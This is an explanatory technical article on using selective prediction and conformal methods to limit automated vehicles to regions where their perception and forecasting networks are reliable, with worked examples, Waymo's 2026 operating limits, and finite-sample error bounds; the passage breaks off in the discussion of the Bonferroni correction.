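# Selective prediction and conformal guarantees for limiting automated driving to reliable regions

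## What does it mean to limit an automated vehicle to the region where it is reliable?

An automated driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that steers, brakes and monitors the road in place of a person. It relies heavily on neural networks trained on recorded driving. Perception networks find pedestrians, vehicles and lanes in the sensor data, and forecasting networks predict where the pedestrians and vehicles will go next. All these networks make more mistakes in some conditions than in others. For example, a network that rarely misses a pedestrian at noon may miss many in heavy rain. Developers and regulators therefore restrict where, when and in what weather a vehicle may drive itself.

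Two statistical methods offer formal grounds for such a restriction. Selective prediction lets a model decline some inputs and bounds its error on the rest. Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one at a stated rate. How useful either method is for a vehicle depends on the kind of restriction.

### The operational design domain

Engineers call this restriction an operational design domain, or ODD. The usual definition comes from J3016, a standard that the engineering association SAE International published as *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The standard sorts driving automation into six levels, from none (Level 0) to full (Level 5); from Level 3 upwards, the system performs the complete driving task while it is active. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for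 Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) quotes the standard's definition of the ODD as the operating conditions in which a system or feature is "specifically designed to function". These conditions may concern weather, geography, time of day, or the presence or absence of certain traffic and road features.

That definition states what the designers intended but includes no measure of how well they succeeded. Shakeri's own definition adds the word "safely" and treats the ODD as a subset of everything a vehicle might meet on the road. In the paper's example, the system may operate on motorways, where pedestrians are prohibited, at up to 60 km/h. Each of these three conditions compares one attribute (road type, presence of pedestrians, speed) with a value, so it is either true or false at any time and place. An ODD is also specific to one system, so it changes if the maker swaps a sensor.

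The common format for defining an operational design domain (ODD) is ISO 34503, from the International Organization for Standardization. According to ISO (2023), the standard covers a hierarchical taxonomy of operating conditions and the format of an ODD definition. It doesn't cover basic test procedures for the attributes or requirements for monitoring them, so a maker could follow it fully and still be wrong about where the car is reliable.

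### Waymo's limits in November 2026

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars in the state, publishes the operational design domains (ODDs) it approves in *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025). Mercedes-Benz may operate on certain freeways and highways in daytime at up to 40 mph, but not on flooded highways or in snowstorms or heavy smoke, dust or fog. Waymo, which runs taxis without drivers, may operate in several counties and dozens of cities at any hour, at any speed and in all "rain, fog, and other conditions".

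Waymo's actual operating limits in 2026 were tighter and changed several times. The company began running driverless cars on California freeways in November 2025, paused freeway service in May 2026, partly because cars had tried to drive through construction sites, and resumed it in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On 11 November the DMV barred its driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Two incidents led to the order, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and another tried to pass Highway Patrol units that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets. Until then it had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 US operating areas, as Aguilar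 Prieto reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

Weather adds further limits. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) claims that the system already handles rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that the company was still working towards handling snowier winter weather. *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Waymo stopped its whole Bay Area service on 23 November 2026 because forecasters expected a severe storm on top of unusually high tides. The main limits that day were that the cars could drive only on surface streets in the cities Waymo serves, and not in the Bay Area at all.

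### Boundary first, or measurement first

Engineers usually define the ODD first and then test inside it, and California has made that order law. The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which the agency approved on 28 April 2026 (Fredly, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026), requires the manufacturer of an ordinary passenger car to name the ODD and certify that it has designed the car to be incapable of driving itself outside it. Before applying, the manufacturer must also complete at least 50,000 test miles throughout the intended ODD. The ODD also determines what the tests cover, because the scenarios a vehicle may encounter depend on it, according to ASAM, a standards body for vehicle development.

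Companies don't always define the use case and the ODD in the same order. For *Setting AI in context*, Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 people at suppliers, carmakers and related bodies about where an ODD comes from. One described starting with a use case, finding the context in which it occurs, and deriving the ODD from that context. Another described writing an initial ODD, reducing the use cases to fit it, and widening it as the team learned what the system could do. In the second account, the team already uses what it knows about the system's performance to move the ODD's boundary, though informally.

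An ODD may not be enough, because people write it in words such as "light rain" or "divided motorway", while the network receives pixels and laser points. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, treat these as two distributions, one over conditions that humans describe and one over sensor data, and argue that nobody can specify the first in enough detail to determine the second. The network's error rate need not jump where the wording changes. For example, "freeway" was one item in Waymo's description, but the incidents that led to the ban were concentrated in a small part of freeway driving, around construction closures and police traffic breaks.

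The reverse approach starts from measurements. The developer collects labelled data across many conditions, measures how often the model fails in each, and draws the boundary around the conditions where the failure rate stays below a limit. The result is a declared region, which is a set of conditions, described before driving, in which the system may operate and for which someone claims an error bound. An ODD, by contrast, can exist without an error bound. People still have to choose the attributes, however, and a condition with little data has to be left out, however well the car might do there. The DMV's freeway ban was loosely a case of changing a boundary in response to measurements, but those measurements were incidents on public roads.

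### Two kinds of region

A developer that knows much about where its model fails can use that knowledge to restrict the vehicle in two ways. An attribute region uses facts that can be established beforehand, such as "dry, daylight, under 50 km/h". A score region uses a number that the system computes as it drives, such as "accept when confidence exceeds *t*".

The two can differ greatly, as a hypothetical example shows. A car drives through a town at 40 km/h in the rain at dusk. Its pedestrian detector draws a box around each person in the camera image and gives the box a confidence score between 0 and 1. The car accepts boxes that score above 0.8.

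The first pedestrian wears a pale coat and stands under a street lamp. The detector scores the box at 0.97, so the score rule accepts it. The attribute rule "dry, daylight, under 50 km/h" refuses every detection that evening, however clear the image is, because two of its three conditions fail.

Suppose the developer widens the attribute region to include dusk and light rain, perhaps because average results there looked good. The second pedestrian, in a dark coat, appears against a wet road full of reflected headlights, and the box gets a score of 0.55. This time the attribute rule accepts and the score rule abstains.

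The third pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and the detector draws no box. A threshold on box scores can't reject this case because there is no box to score. The widened attribute rule doesn't reject it either. A score for the whole image might help, but a network can also assign high confidence to an image it gets wrong.

A dispatcher can check at noon whether a trip at six will fall inside an attribute region, and a regulator can read the region's definition and object to it. Waymo could announce its Bay Area pause on a Sunday for four o'clock the next morning only because storms and tides can be forecast. Nobody can look up a score region on a map or in a forecast, because it is determined frame by frame. It also changes whenever the developer retrains the network.

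A score, on the other hand, can respond to conditions that no forecast contains. Waymo has said that it monitors forecasts, alerts and live weather and adjusts its operations to them. Its cars still drove into flooded streets in Atlanta in May 2026, and a month earlier floodwater in San Antonio had carried an empty one into a creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). The possibility of flash flooding in a city that day is an attribute an operator can know in advance, but usually no one can know in advance whether a given street will be under water at a given minute. A score helps here only if it drops when the camera faces a flooded road, which needs separate evidence.

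A vehicle can use both kinds, relying on attributes to decide whether to set out and on scores to decide what to accept on the way. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) describes one intermediate design, proposed by Colwell and colleagues, in which monitors track the health of the vehicle's components during the drive. A manager module tightens the ODD according to their readings, and another monitor checks whether the car is still inside the tightened ODD.

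### Abstaining needs a fallback

When an attribute rule excludes a trip before it begins, the ride is cancelled, but a score rule can make the vehicle abstain in traffic, where a car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second. Abstaining is safe only if the vehicle has a fallback, meaning it can slow down, stop safely or hand over control without the missing answer.

The level of automation determines who or what provides the fallback. At Level 3, it can be a person. California's rules define a "fallback-ready user" who sits in the driver's seat and can respond to a request to take over. An empty robotaxi has no such person and must bring itself to a safe state. Stopping does not always achieve this. For example, CBS News lists robotaxis that shut down during a San Francisco power outage among Waymo's problems.

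Nolte and colleagues observe that a change of tactics, such as driving more cautiously, can take seconds, while critical errors need correction much faster. They want a vehicle to adapt its decisions to its remaining capabilities, and they think it may also need a separate, redundant fallback layer. How often the fallback is triggered also matters. A detector that processes ten images a second and abstains on one in a hundred will abstain every ten seconds on average. Passengers would not accept hard braking that often, so the response has to be mild or the abstentions much rarer.

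### What the two methods offer

Both methods rely on a calibration set, which is labelled data that the developer keeps out of training and uses only to set a threshold. For the pedestrian detector, it might contain several thousand images in which people have marked every pedestrian by hand. The data must be separate because the network was fitted to its training images, so its error rate on them is usually lower than on new images.

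Selective prediction pairs a model with a rule that either accepts an input, in which case the model answers, or abstains. The acceptance rate is the share of inputs that the model answers, and the selective risk is the average loss on those inputs. A stricter score threshold lowers the acceptance rate and, if the score is informative, the selective risk too. Counting the errors among accepted calibration cases at each threshold is a first step towards a bound on future errors. The method naturally yields a score region, although an acceptance rule can also test attributes.

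Conformal prediction always gives an answer, but instead of a single class, box or future position it returns a prediction set, such as a box with a margin around it. The calibration set determines how wide the margin must be for the prediction set to contain the truth at a chosen rate, say 90% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate, because an inaccurate network gets wide margins. It does require the new and calibration cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together leaves their joint distribution unchanged. A wide set does not itself make the system abstain, so the planner has to act on it, for example by keeping clear of the entire enlarged box.

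The word "coverage" has two meanings here. In selective prediction, it is the share of inputs on which the model makes a prediction. In conformal prediction, it is the probability that the prediction set contains the true value. A selective model with 90% coverage abstains on a tenth of its inputs and may be wrong on any number of the others, whereas a conformal predictor with 90% coverage always returns a set, which misses the true value a tenth of the time. "Acceptance rate" is a clearer name for the first quantity and leaves "coverage" for the second.

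### The three parts of a claim

The claim "the detector misses at most one pedestrian in a thousand" leaves out most of what one would need to check it. A formal claim must specify what counts as a failure, which population the rate applies to, and with what confidence it holds.

The first term to define is failure. The detector might draw no box around a person, draw one that covers only half of them, or miss them in one image and find them in the next. The definition must also specify whether some failures count more than others. Abrecht and colleagues note that machine learning typically gives every example equal weight, while safety engineers calculate risk as exposure times severity, so that missing a pedestrian in the car's path matters more than missing one behind a fence.

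The population over which the miss rate is averaged matters just as much. Suppose the car misses 0.5% of pedestrians in good conditions and 5.5% at dusk in rain, and that it meets a tenth of all pedestrians at dusk in rain and the rest in good conditions. The overall miss rate is then 1%, which badly understates the rate for pedestrians at dusk in rain.

A two-level guarantee includes a confidence level because the threshold depends somewhat on which few thousand images are sampled for calibration, and an unlucky sample can make the threshold too lax. The confidence level is how often the error rate would meet its target over repeated draws of the calibration set.

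With all three in place, the claim might be that, with 95% confidence over the draw of the calibration set, the detector fails to draw a box around at most one in a thousand of the pedestrians it meets in dry daylight at under 50 km/h in Phoenix who stand within 40 metres of the car for half a second or more. California's 50,000-mile minimum specifies only the population, which is the intended ODD. Any failure rate or confidence level would have to come from the safety case that the manufacturer describes in its application.

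## How does a model decide when to abstain, and how is the trade-off measured?

Formally, a selective predictor is a pair of functions $(f, g)$. The model $f$ turns an input $x$, such as an image of an object, into an answer $f(x)$, such as the object's class. The selection function $g$ equals 1 when the system accepts the input and 0 when it abstains. Write $\ell(f(x), y)$ for the loss when the truth is $y$. For a classifier this is usually 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The acceptance rate $\phi$ and the selective risk $R$ are then

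$$\phi = E[g(X)], \qquad R = \frac{E[\ell(f(X), Y)\, g(X)]}{E[g(X)]},$$

where $E$ is the average over the inputs that the vehicle meets. A model that answers 800 of 1,000 inputs and gets 16 of them wrong has an acceptance rate of 80% and a selective risk of 2%. The other 200 inputs don't count towards the risk, even if the model would have got every one of them wrong.

Where $g$ is a threshold on a confidence score, the developer has to choose both the score and the threshold.

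### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and abstaining costs $c$, somewhere between 0 and 1. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the most likely class given the input. Answering with that class has an expected cost of $1 - p(x)$, and answering with any other class costs at least as much. Abstaining always costs $c$. So the system should abstain when $1 - p(x) > c$, which is the same as

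$$p(x) < 1 - c.$$

The choice made for one input doesn't change the penalty for any other, so choosing the option with the lower expected penalty for each input also minimizes the average penalty. If the penalty for abstaining is a twentieth of the penalty for an error, the system should answer only when the top class has a probability of at least 0.95.

This is Chow's rule. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) traces the reject option to a 1957 paper by Chow, and *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) cites Chow's 1970 paper for the optimal regions in which to abstain.

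The same argument applies when some errors are worse than others, as they are on the road. Let $q$ be the probability that a pedestrian is present, and suppose that missing one carries a loss of 1, braking for nobody a loss of 0.1 and abstaining a loss of 0.01. Answering "nobody" has an expected loss of $q$, and answering "pedestrian" has an expected loss of $0.1(1 - q)$. Both exceed 0.01 when $q$ lies between 0.01 and 0.9, so the system should abstain in that range, answering "nobody" only when it is at least 99% certain and "pedestrian" only when it is at least 90% certain.

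The harm caused by abstaining also depends on the fallback. Slowing down on an empty street does little harm, while stopping in a motorway lane may be nearly as bad as the error it avoids. A single fixed threshold does not account for this difference.

### Scores in place of true probabilities

Chow's rule requires the true probability of each class given the input, which is unknown in practice. The usual substitute is softmax confidence. A classifier computes a raw number for each class, and the softmax function turns these into positive values that add up to one. The largest value is the network's confidence, which may be far from its actual accuracy. Suppose a network assigns a confidence of 0.97 to each input in a group but is right on only 90% of them. If the loss for abstaining is $c = 0.05$, the rule accepts them all, with an expected loss of 0.10 each, twice the loss for abstaining.

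Abstention depends on how confidence scores rank the inputs. If the ranking is right, the developer can compensate for inflated scores by raising the threshold. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) defines a good confidence function as one that gives lower confidence to inputs with higher loss.

An ensemble can also provide the score, but it takes more computation. The developer trains several networks from different random starting points and uses their average confidence or their disagreement as the score. Monte Carlo dropout produces a similar score from one network by running it repeatedly with random units switched off, though Geifman and El-Yaniv note that this can take hundreds of runs per prediction.

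Another option is to measure how far an input lies from the training data. Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, fit a probability density to the internal features that a forecasting network computes for its training scenes. A scene counts as novel if its features fall where the density is low. Novelty can rank errors poorly, however, because some novel scenes are easy to forecast and some familiar ones are hard.

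A developer can also train the score. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Corbière, 2022) bases it on the probability that the network gave to the true class, which tends to be low when the network is wrong. This probability is available only for labelled data, so a second network, ConfidNet, learns to predict it from the input.

SelectiveNet trains the selection function together with the model. A shared body of layers feeds three output heads. The prediction head gives the answer, and the selection head gives a number between 0 and 1 that serves as the score. For a target acceptance rate $a$, training minimises

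$$\hat R + \lambda \max(0,\, a - \hat\phi)^2,$$

where $\hat R$ and $\hat\phi$ are the selective risk and acceptance rate on the training data and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for accepting too little. The network can thus specialise, like a student who may choose five of ten exam questions and revises only five topics. The danger is that it specialises too early and neglects everything else before it has learned useful features. The third head prevents this by predicting every training case, and it has no role after training.

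Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SelectiveNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network had an error rate of 6.79% when it answered everything. With 90% of the images accepted, the error rate on those images was 2.43% for SelectiveNet and 2.89% for a plain softmax threshold. At 70% acceptance, the rates were 0.32% and 0.42%. Most of the improvement came from abstaining at all, and the trained head added a little. The trained head's advantage may not carry over to other data. Pugnana and colleagues compared 18 methods on 44 image and tabular datasets and found no clear winner, and most differences were not statistically significant.

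### The risk-coverage curve

Suppose a classifier labels ten objects, and someone then checks the labels. The table lists the objects from highest to lowest confidence, and each row shows what happens if the system accepts the label for that object and all those above it.

| Confidence | Answer | Acceptance rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% |
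| 0.95 | wrong | 30% | 33.3% |
| 0.92 | right | 40% | 25.0% |
| 0.88 | right | 50% | 20.0% |
| 0.81 | right | 60% | 16.7% |
| 0.74 | right | 70% | 14.3% |
| 0.66 | wrong | 80% | 25.0% |
| 0.58 | right | 90% | 22.2% |
| 0.51 | wrong | 100% | 30.0% |

Plotting the last column against the one before it gives the risk-coverage curve. Raising the threshold doesn't always lower the risk. Moving it from 0.74 to 0.95 more than doubles the risk, because the system discards four correct answers and keeps a confident error.

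Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it, where smaller is better. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning, computes this area by joining the points with straight lines. For these ten cases, the area between 10% and 100% acceptance is 0.172. A perfect ranking, with the three errors last, would give 0.050, and a random ranking would average 0.27.

The area under the curve gives heavy weight to acceptance rates that no vehicle would use. Suppose the first and third cases swap places, so that the most confident answer is wrong. The area rises to 0.272, about the same as for a random order, although the risk does not change at any acceptance rate from 30% upwards. The measured risk is also noisiest at low acceptance rates. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) warns against interpreting risks measured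 on fewer than 50 accepted predictions.

The area also does not separate how often the model is right from how well the score ranks its errors. A model that is wrong on 5% of cases and ranks them at random has an expected area of 0.045. This is better than the 0.050 of the model in the table with a perfect ranking, even though a random score is useless for deciding when to abstain.

One remedy is to report the risk at a few fixed acceptance rates, such as 80% and 90%. But a single rate can also make a method look better than it is, and *The Confidence Gate Theorem* cites a 2024 critique in which Traub and colleagues argue for summaries over many thresholds. Such summaries seem right for comparing methods, but a car runs with one threshold at a time, and its developer needs the risk at that threshold.

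### Fixing the risk or fixing the acceptance rate

There are two standard ways to choose the threshold. The developer can set a maximum risk $r$ and accept as much as possible, or set a minimum acceptance rate $a$ and make the risk as small as possible:

$$\max \phi \ \text{ subject to } R \le r, \qquad \min R \ \text{ subject to } \phi \ge a.$$

In the ten-case example, a maximum risk of 20% gives a threshold of 0.74, which accepts seven cases at a risk of 14.3%. A minimum acceptance rate of 80% gives a threshold of 0.58, which accepts nine cases at a risk of 22.2%. Accepting eight cases would also meet that minimum, but at a higher risk of 25%.

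If the true class probabilities were known, accepting only cases whose top probability exceeds a threshold would solve both problems, because replacing an accepted case with a rejected one that has a higher top probability could only lower the risk.

A safety claim needs the first version because it specifies an error rate, but the system may then accept almost nothing. The second version suits a fallback with limited capacity, such as remote staff who can handle only so many requests, but it doesn't limit the risk. Even a high acceptance rate may trigger the fallback too often on the road.

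The two versions also need different data. Developers can set an acceptance rate with unlabelled images, as long as the network was not trained on them. When Geifman and El-Yaniv set a softmax threshold to accept 75% of training images, it accepted only 64% of test images. Setting a risk requires labels, and the risk observed on calibration cases is only an estimate until the developer adds a margin for sampling error.

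### Forecasting on the Shifts dataset

The largest public test of these ideas on driving data is the motion-prediction part of the Shifts dataset. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) describes 600,000 ten-second scenes that the Russian company Yandex recorded with its self-driving cars in six locations, three seasons and four kinds of weather. A model receives the map and the movements of surrounding road users in the first five seconds and must predict where the vehicles go in the next five. It can output up to five weighted paths, and it gives one uncertainty score for the whole forecast.

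The training set consists of 388,406 scenes from Moscow without rain, sleet or snow. The evaluation set has 26,865 scenes of the same kind and 9,939 shifted ones from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, some with rain or snow. Yandex oversampled scenes in which its own forecasting system had made mistakes, so the error figures are a poor measure of how often forecasts fail in ordinary driving.

Malinin and colleagues score the models with an error-retention curve. It resembles a risk-coverage curve, but it keeps the rejected cases and replaces their predictions with the truth, so they count as zero error. At 80% acceptance, the ten-case example has a selective risk of 2 in 8 and a retention error of 2 in 10. The calculation assumes a perfect fallback, such as a human expert who answers every rejected case correctly. With a random ranking, the curve is on average a straight line from zero to the model's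 mean error, so the area under it is half that error.

The first challenge on the dataset, in 2021, produced several stronger forecasters. *Estimating Uncertainty For Vehicle Motion Prediction on Yandex Shifts Dataset* (Pustynnikov and Eremeev, 2021) describes the second-place entry. Wiederer and colleagues later trained a small network to predict the forecasting error directly. The table gives the average distance in metres between predicted and true positions, weighted over the proposed paths, and the area under the retention curve for that distance.

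| Forecaster | Dry Moscow | Shifted | All | Retention area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, one imitation network | 1.104 | 1.407 | 1.164 | 0.293 |
| Baseline, five imitation networks | 1.028 | 1.299 | 1.082 | 0.258 |
| Pustynnikov and Eremeev | not reported | not reported | 1.326 | 0.327 |
| Wiederer and colleagues | 1.031 | 1.234 | 1.072 | 0.232 |

The five-network baseline's error was 26% higher on the shifted scenes, but its uncertainty was still useful, since a random ranking would have given an area of about 0.54. For the forecaster of Wiederer and colleagues, a random ranking gives an area of 0.536 and a perfect ranking gives 0.190, so their score achieves nearly nine-tenths of the possible improvement over a random ranking.

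The ranking of the methods depends on the error measure. At a T-junction where cars turn left or right, a forecast that goes straight ahead minimises the weighted distance, although no car will do that. Malinin and colleagues therefore also use a likelihood measure, which penalises a forecast for giving the true path a low probability. The retention area for that measure (lower is better) was 10.57 for the five-network baseline, 8.637 for the third-placed entry, described in *3rd Place Solution for NeurIPS 2021 Shifts Challenge* (Tseng, Lin and colleagues, 2021), 2.619 for the second-placed entry, by Pustynnikov and Eremeev, and 2.207 for the entry by Wiederer and colleagues. The second-placed entry's area was about a quarter of the baseline's by likelihood, but it did worse than the baseline by distance.

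### Abstaining in detection and planning

Detectors, unlike forecasters, have a problem with abstaining: if the software deletes a doubtful box, the planner receives an empty road, which is possibly the most dangerous answer. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) avoids this by treating detections below the confidence threshold as possible unknown objects. *SUPER-AD* (2025) does something similar for segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel. It marks each pixel as drivable, non-drivable or uncertain, and the planner uses the uncertain areas as guidance instead of simply excluding them. Neither approach can recover a pedestrian for whom the detector produced no signal.

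A model that uses a score threshold to decide when to abstain does so more often in bad conditions. *Beyond Confidence* (2025) tests camera and laser (LiDAR) perception and reports that the abstention rate rises from 13.5% to 63.4% as the environment gets worse. This increase is appropriate, but at the higher rate the system depends on its fallback for nearly two-thirds of its inputs.

*Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) measured the possible downside of such a fallback. It tested an end-to-end planner, a network that turns sensor data into a planned path, on a benchmark of 12,146 recorded moments. One of its uncertainty scores groups the candidate paths by direction and measures how evenly the planner's ratings are spread across the groups. When the uncertainty exceeded a threshold, the system replaced the chosen path with the nearest of 20 generally safe ones.

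Depending on the uncertainty score, the fallback raised the no-collision score from 98.4 to between 99.1 and 99.7, but progress along the route fell from 86.5 to between 8 and 13. The overall score dropped from 90.3 to about 65. This loss of progress suggests that the fallback took over most of the time, so the result reflects that threshold and fallback more than abstention in general. Sima and colleagues propose adjusting the network during the drive to reduce its uncertainty, which kept progress at about 86 and also improved the no-collision score. But reducing uncertainty doesn't necessarily reduce the chance of error, and the developer calibrated the network as it was before these adjustments.

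### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

The main objection to using confidence to decide when to abstain is that it may be least reliable where the vehicle most depends on it. Corbière writes that neural networks tend to give over-confident predictions in situations missing from their training data, when they ought to abstain. Softmax helps explain why. It divides a total probability of one among the classes in the training data, so even when an object belongs to none of them, "car", "cyclist" and the rest still share the full probability, and one of them may get nearly all of it.

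On Shifts, however, the score ranked errors almost as well after the city and weather changed. Wiederer and colleagues report a retention area of 0.222 for the familiar scenes, from dry Moscow, and 0.272 for the shifted ones. A random ranking would give half the mean error, which is 0.516 and 0.617 respectively. The score therefore cut the area to 43% of the random value in the familiar scenes and 44% in the shifted ones.

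The same score was barely better than guessing at telling whether a scene was shifted, with an AUROC of 52.3% against 50% for guessing. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure for this task and gives the chance that the score ranks a random shifted scene above a random familiar one. The density-based score did slightly better at 56.8%, but it ranked errors much worse, with a retention area of 0.440 against 0.232 for the first score.

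Recognising an unfamiliar scene therefore seems to be a different task from recognising a likely error. *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025) similarly found that, in fetal ultrasound, models that were better at detecting shifted images were worse at abstaining on errors. Error ranking is the more relevant test for limiting a car's errors.

The Shifts result is encouraging but covers a fairly mild change. The forecasters receive positions and speeds that Yandex's perception system has already extracted, so they never have to interpret a camera image obscured by rain. For image classifiers, *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) found that two new scores based on margins, roughly the top class's lead over its rivals, were more reliable than existing scores. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which compares confidence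 with distance in feature space, notes that uncertainty estimates can deteriorate sharply under shift and that results depend on the classifier and the score.

Risk can rise even when the score still ranks correct boxes above wrong ones as well as before. Suppose that a threshold accepts 90% of correct boxes and 10% of wrong ones, in both clear weather and rain. If 100 of 1,000 boxes are wrong in clear weather, the system accepts 810 correct and 10 wrong boxes, a risk of 1.2%. If 300 of 1,000 are wrong in rain, it accepts 630 correct and 30 wrong boxes, a risk of 4.5%, which is nearly four times as high.

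Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested whether thresholds for accepting car detections from laser scans still work when conditions change. They chose thresholds that kept the share of wrong boxes among the accepted ones below a limit in one condition, then applied them in another. When they treated every frame as independent, some thresholds led to shares above the limit at far distance, in rain, and with another dataset and detector. The AUROC for separating correct boxes from wrong ones, a common summary metric, did not fall in rain, so it did not reveal the problem. The thresholds that stayed within the limit rejected most of the correct boxes.

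Consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, though, so counting separate recordings is more defensible. By that count, neither of the two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, had enough recordings to show that any limit was met, and none of the transferred thresholds was shown to fail. A developer who wants to rely on a clear-weather threshold in rain would therefore need to test it on many separate rainy drives.

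## How can an error rate on the accepted cases be guaranteed from finite data?

To turn the error rate measured on calibration cases into a guarantee, a developer adds a margin for sampling error. The margin depends on how many cases the model accepted, how many of those it got wrong, and whether the developer chose the threshold before or after looking at the errors.

### A threshold fixed in advance

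Suppose a developer has 10,000 labelled scenes and fixes the threshold before looking at any of them. The model accepts 6,000 scenes and gets 30 of them wrong, so the observed selective risk is 0.5%.

If the scenes are independent draws from the conditions that the vehicle will meet, every accepted scene has the same probability of being an error, namely the true selective risk. The number of errors among $n$ accepted scenes then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a biased coin. After counting $k$ errors, the developer solves

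$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta$$

for the rate $b$. The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ errors or fewer if the true rate is $b$, and $\delta$ is the chance of a false guarantee that the developer will tolerate, here 5%.

With 30 errors in 6,000 scenes, $b$ is about 0.68%. At that rate the model would make about 41 errors on average, and 30 or fewer only 5% of the time. If the true rate were higher, 30 or fewer errors would be even rarer. The guarantee therefore has two levels, because it says that the selective risk is at most $b$ and that this claim is false for at most 5% of calibration samples. With the same observed error rate, $b$ would fall to 0.55% for ten times as many scenes and rise to 1.3% for a tenth as many.

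This is the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, bound, which *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes as the tightest possible in this setting. Hoeffding's inequality, which *Knowing When Not to Answer* applies at a fixed threshold, is simpler but can be much looser. Its one-sided form gives 2.1%, because it allows for the largest variance that any error rate could produce. The textbook normal approximation gives 0.65%, which is slightly too low. *SIFT* (2026), a paper on checking the reasoning of language models, notes that a bound of this kind holds only in the limit of large samples. The approximation fails completely when the model makes no errors in the sample, because the margin is then zero.

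### Choosing the threshold on the same data

Developers rarely know a good threshold in advance. They usually try several on the calibration set and keep the one that accepts the most cases while its bound stays below the target, which breaks the guarantee.

Suppose the target is 0.75% and the developer tries 20 thresholds, all with a true risk just above the target. Each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be up to 64%, and the developer would then pick one that passed. The results are not independent, because a loose threshold accepts everything a strict one does, so the real chance is lower, but it is usually still above 5%.

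The simplest fix is to compute the bound for each of the $K$ candidate thresholds with $\delta/K$ in place of $\delta$. The chance that any of these bounds fails is then at most the sum of their individual failure chances, $\delta$ (the union bound), so the developer may pick any threshold after seeing all the results. With 20 thresholds, the tolerated failure chance for each falls from 5% to 0.25%, and 30 errors in 6,000 cases then support an upper bound of 0.81% on the error rate.

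### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv use binary search to try to reduce the number of thresholds that the guarantee must cover. Their algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, sorts the $m$ calibration cases by confidence and uses the confidence of the middle case as its first threshold. It counts the errors among the accepted cases and computes the exact bound. The algorithm then lowers the threshold to accept more cases if the bound is below the target risk, and raises it otherwise. Each step halves the remaining range, so the search takes about $\log_2 m$ steps. The algorithm returns the last threshold with its bound.

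Each step of the search gets an equal share of the allowed failure probability. With 10,000 cases, the search takes 14 steps, so each bound may fail with a probability of 0.36%. If the search ended at a threshold with 30 errors in 6,000 accepted cases, the bound on the error rate would be 0.80%. The developer still has to compare the final bound with the target, because a score that ranks errors badly can leave the bound far from the target.

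The published proof is a sketch, and it seems to have a gap. It applies the bound at every step as if the threshold were fixed in advance, but the search chooses each new threshold based on the errors it has just counted. At the second step, for example, the search may test either of two thresholds, so either of two bounds could fail, but the proof accounts for only one possible failure. The effect may well be small. In all 38 experiments in the paper's tables, the error rate on separate test images stayed below the bound.

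The best-known of those experiments used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into a thousand classes. A network called ResNet-50 made five guesses for each image, and its answer counted as right if the true class was among them. With about 25,000 calibration images, a target error rate of 2% and a tolerated 0.1% chance of exceeding it, the algorithm found a threshold that accepted 59.35% of the test images, of which 1.89% were errors. This was a striking result for a deep network in 2017, but networks have improved greatly since then, so the acceptance rate is mainly of historical interest.

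### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of threshold as hypothesis testing. The developer fixes a grid of thresholds before looking at the calibration data, then tries to reject, for each threshold, the hypothesis that its selective risk exceeds the target. The p-value is the probability of seeing so few errors if the true risk were exactly at the target. For a target of 0.75%, 30 errors in 6,000 give a p-value of about 0.011.

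That would be convincing for a single threshold at the 5% level. But testing many hypotheses produces false rejections by chance, so the procedure must limit the probability of even one. The Bonferroni correction does this by requiring a p-value below $\delta/K$, which divides the budget as before. With 20 thresholds the limit is 0.0025, which the example does not meet.

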